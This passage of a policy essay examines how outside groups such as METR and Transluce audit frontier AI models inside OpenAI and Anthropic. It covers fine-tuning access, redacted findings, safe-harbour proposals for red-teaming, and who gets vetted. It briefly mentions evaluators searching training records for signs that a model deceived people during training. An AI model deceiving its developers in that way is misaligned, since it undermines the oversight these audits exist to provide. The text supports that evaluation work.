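Transluce's terms help guard against this problem. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Casper and colleagues argued that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had. The full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, but does receive computing power, equipment and a workspace.

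### Whether embedded evaluators can fine-tune

Fine-tuning is largely missing from the published terms. Transluce's terms do not mention it. OpenAI's list of resources, as quoted by Mowshowitz, includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but not the ability to train a model. In its assessment at OpenAI, METR can run "elicitation experiments", meant to draw out what a model can do, and these might include fine-tuning. METR's tools at Anthropic might also include fine-tuning, if Anthropic's own risk teams use it.

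OpenAI explained its earlier reluctance when it tested gpt-oss. It said it had outside experts review its worst-case fine-tuning, rather than do their own, because experiments on that scale needed equipment and expertise that few people outside the major companies had. This reason was reasonable for the most expensive experiments, but it is less convincing for cheap ones like those of Egler and colleagues, or for evaluators who already work on the company's computers.

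The omission may not matter much for the questions these pilots address. Evaluators can search a model's training records for signs that it deceived people during training, without retraining it. But no outside group has publicly agreed to test how OpenAI's or Anthropic's newest models would change under fine-tuning. OpenAI may consider the question academic because customers cannot fine-tune its newest models. The question would have practical importance if someone stole the weights or if OpenAI published a similar model.

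### What METR's first embedded reports contained

METR published the first results of its work inside Anthropic on November 5. They show both the value of the arrangement and its limits.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But it said those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. This finding was probably unwelcome to Anthropic, but the company could not prevent its publication.

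However, readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than a confidential audit, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

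Gyges (2026) disputes this trust in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and ties to the company that an accountant would have to declare as conflicts of interest. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

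Gyges wrote before METR published its November findings, which are some evidence of independence but not of authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which the regulator's examiners work inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its regulator, and the regulator can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish. The November report was only mildly unfavourable, so it does not show what would happen if METR found something that ought to stop a profitable release.

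### Academic access and a legal safe harbour

Programmes open to academics reach far more researchers than jobs inside AI companies do, but they offer less. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models to speed up scientific work. This saves safety researchers money on queries, but Casper and colleagues found query access insufficient. Thinking Machines' grants pay for fine-tuning, but only of the open-weight models on Tinker, and they give the company a veto over publication.

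Tests of harmful behaviour look like misuse, so a company may close the accounts of researchers who work outside a programme, and those researchers may worry that it will sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two voluntary commitments by companies to address these problems. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against people who test its models in good faith and in the public interest, provided they follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. The technical safe harbour would protect the same people from losing their accounts.

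The proposal depends on who decides what counts as good faith. For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition is that the company does not have sole discretion over this, as Meta and Anthropic did under the protections they offered at the time. If a company can decide afterwards that a researcher acted in bad faith, its promise gives researchers very little protection, especially when their work embarrasses the company.

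The case against the technical safe harbour is that people who want to misuse a model could claim to be researchers, and a company cannot tell their intentions from a list of harmful requests. An independent reviewer could reduce the problem, for example by approving projects before they start, as university ethics boards do. This would take some of the decision away from the company but add vetting.

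The services that outside researchers use have changed their practices little since 2024. OpenAI's abuse monitoring hindered the Canadian government team's tests, and Tinker's terms let Thinking Machines alone decide what counts as harmful, an arrangement Longpre and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The embedded evaluators, by contrast, have negotiated contracts that set out what they may do. These contracts give them something like a safe harbour, but it covers only the parties to the contract, not a graduate student who runs the same test through an ordinary account.

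### What vetting protects and whom it leaves out

The case for vetting is strongest for helpful-only versions of the most capable closed models, which no company should offer to every paying customer. Vetting also lets a company share information that would be risky or commercially damaging to publish, such as details of its monitoring systems.

Vetting achieves more the further a closed model is ahead of the best open-weight model. In hacking, that lead is only months, so a company that restricts research access to a model for years would need another justification.

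However, letting companies choose their evaluators can hurt research, because they may prefer those they find easy to work with, even without meaning to. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on several studies before it joined the pilot, and METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. This experience makes them better evaluators, but it also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. New groups lack the track record that would get them admitted, and they need access to build one.

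Vetting also favours questions that someone has already thought to ask. Nobody could have applied for access to study emergent misalignment, because researchers discovered it by accident. Selective programmes tend to turn down small groups with odd ideas.

Some of the harm would disappear if someone other than the company did the vetting. In the United States, auditors of public companies must register with an oversight board and follow common standards, a system Casper and colleagues cite as a precedent. A public body could register AI researchers in the same way and decide disputes about access, so that a company could not exclude a group because of its conclusions. A register might still favour universities and well-known nonprofits. To limit that, companies could require registration only for helpful-only versions of their newest models and let any identified researcher fine-tune older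 ones, while monitoring the results. Hosted fine-tuning worked roughly like this until OpenAI began to close it.
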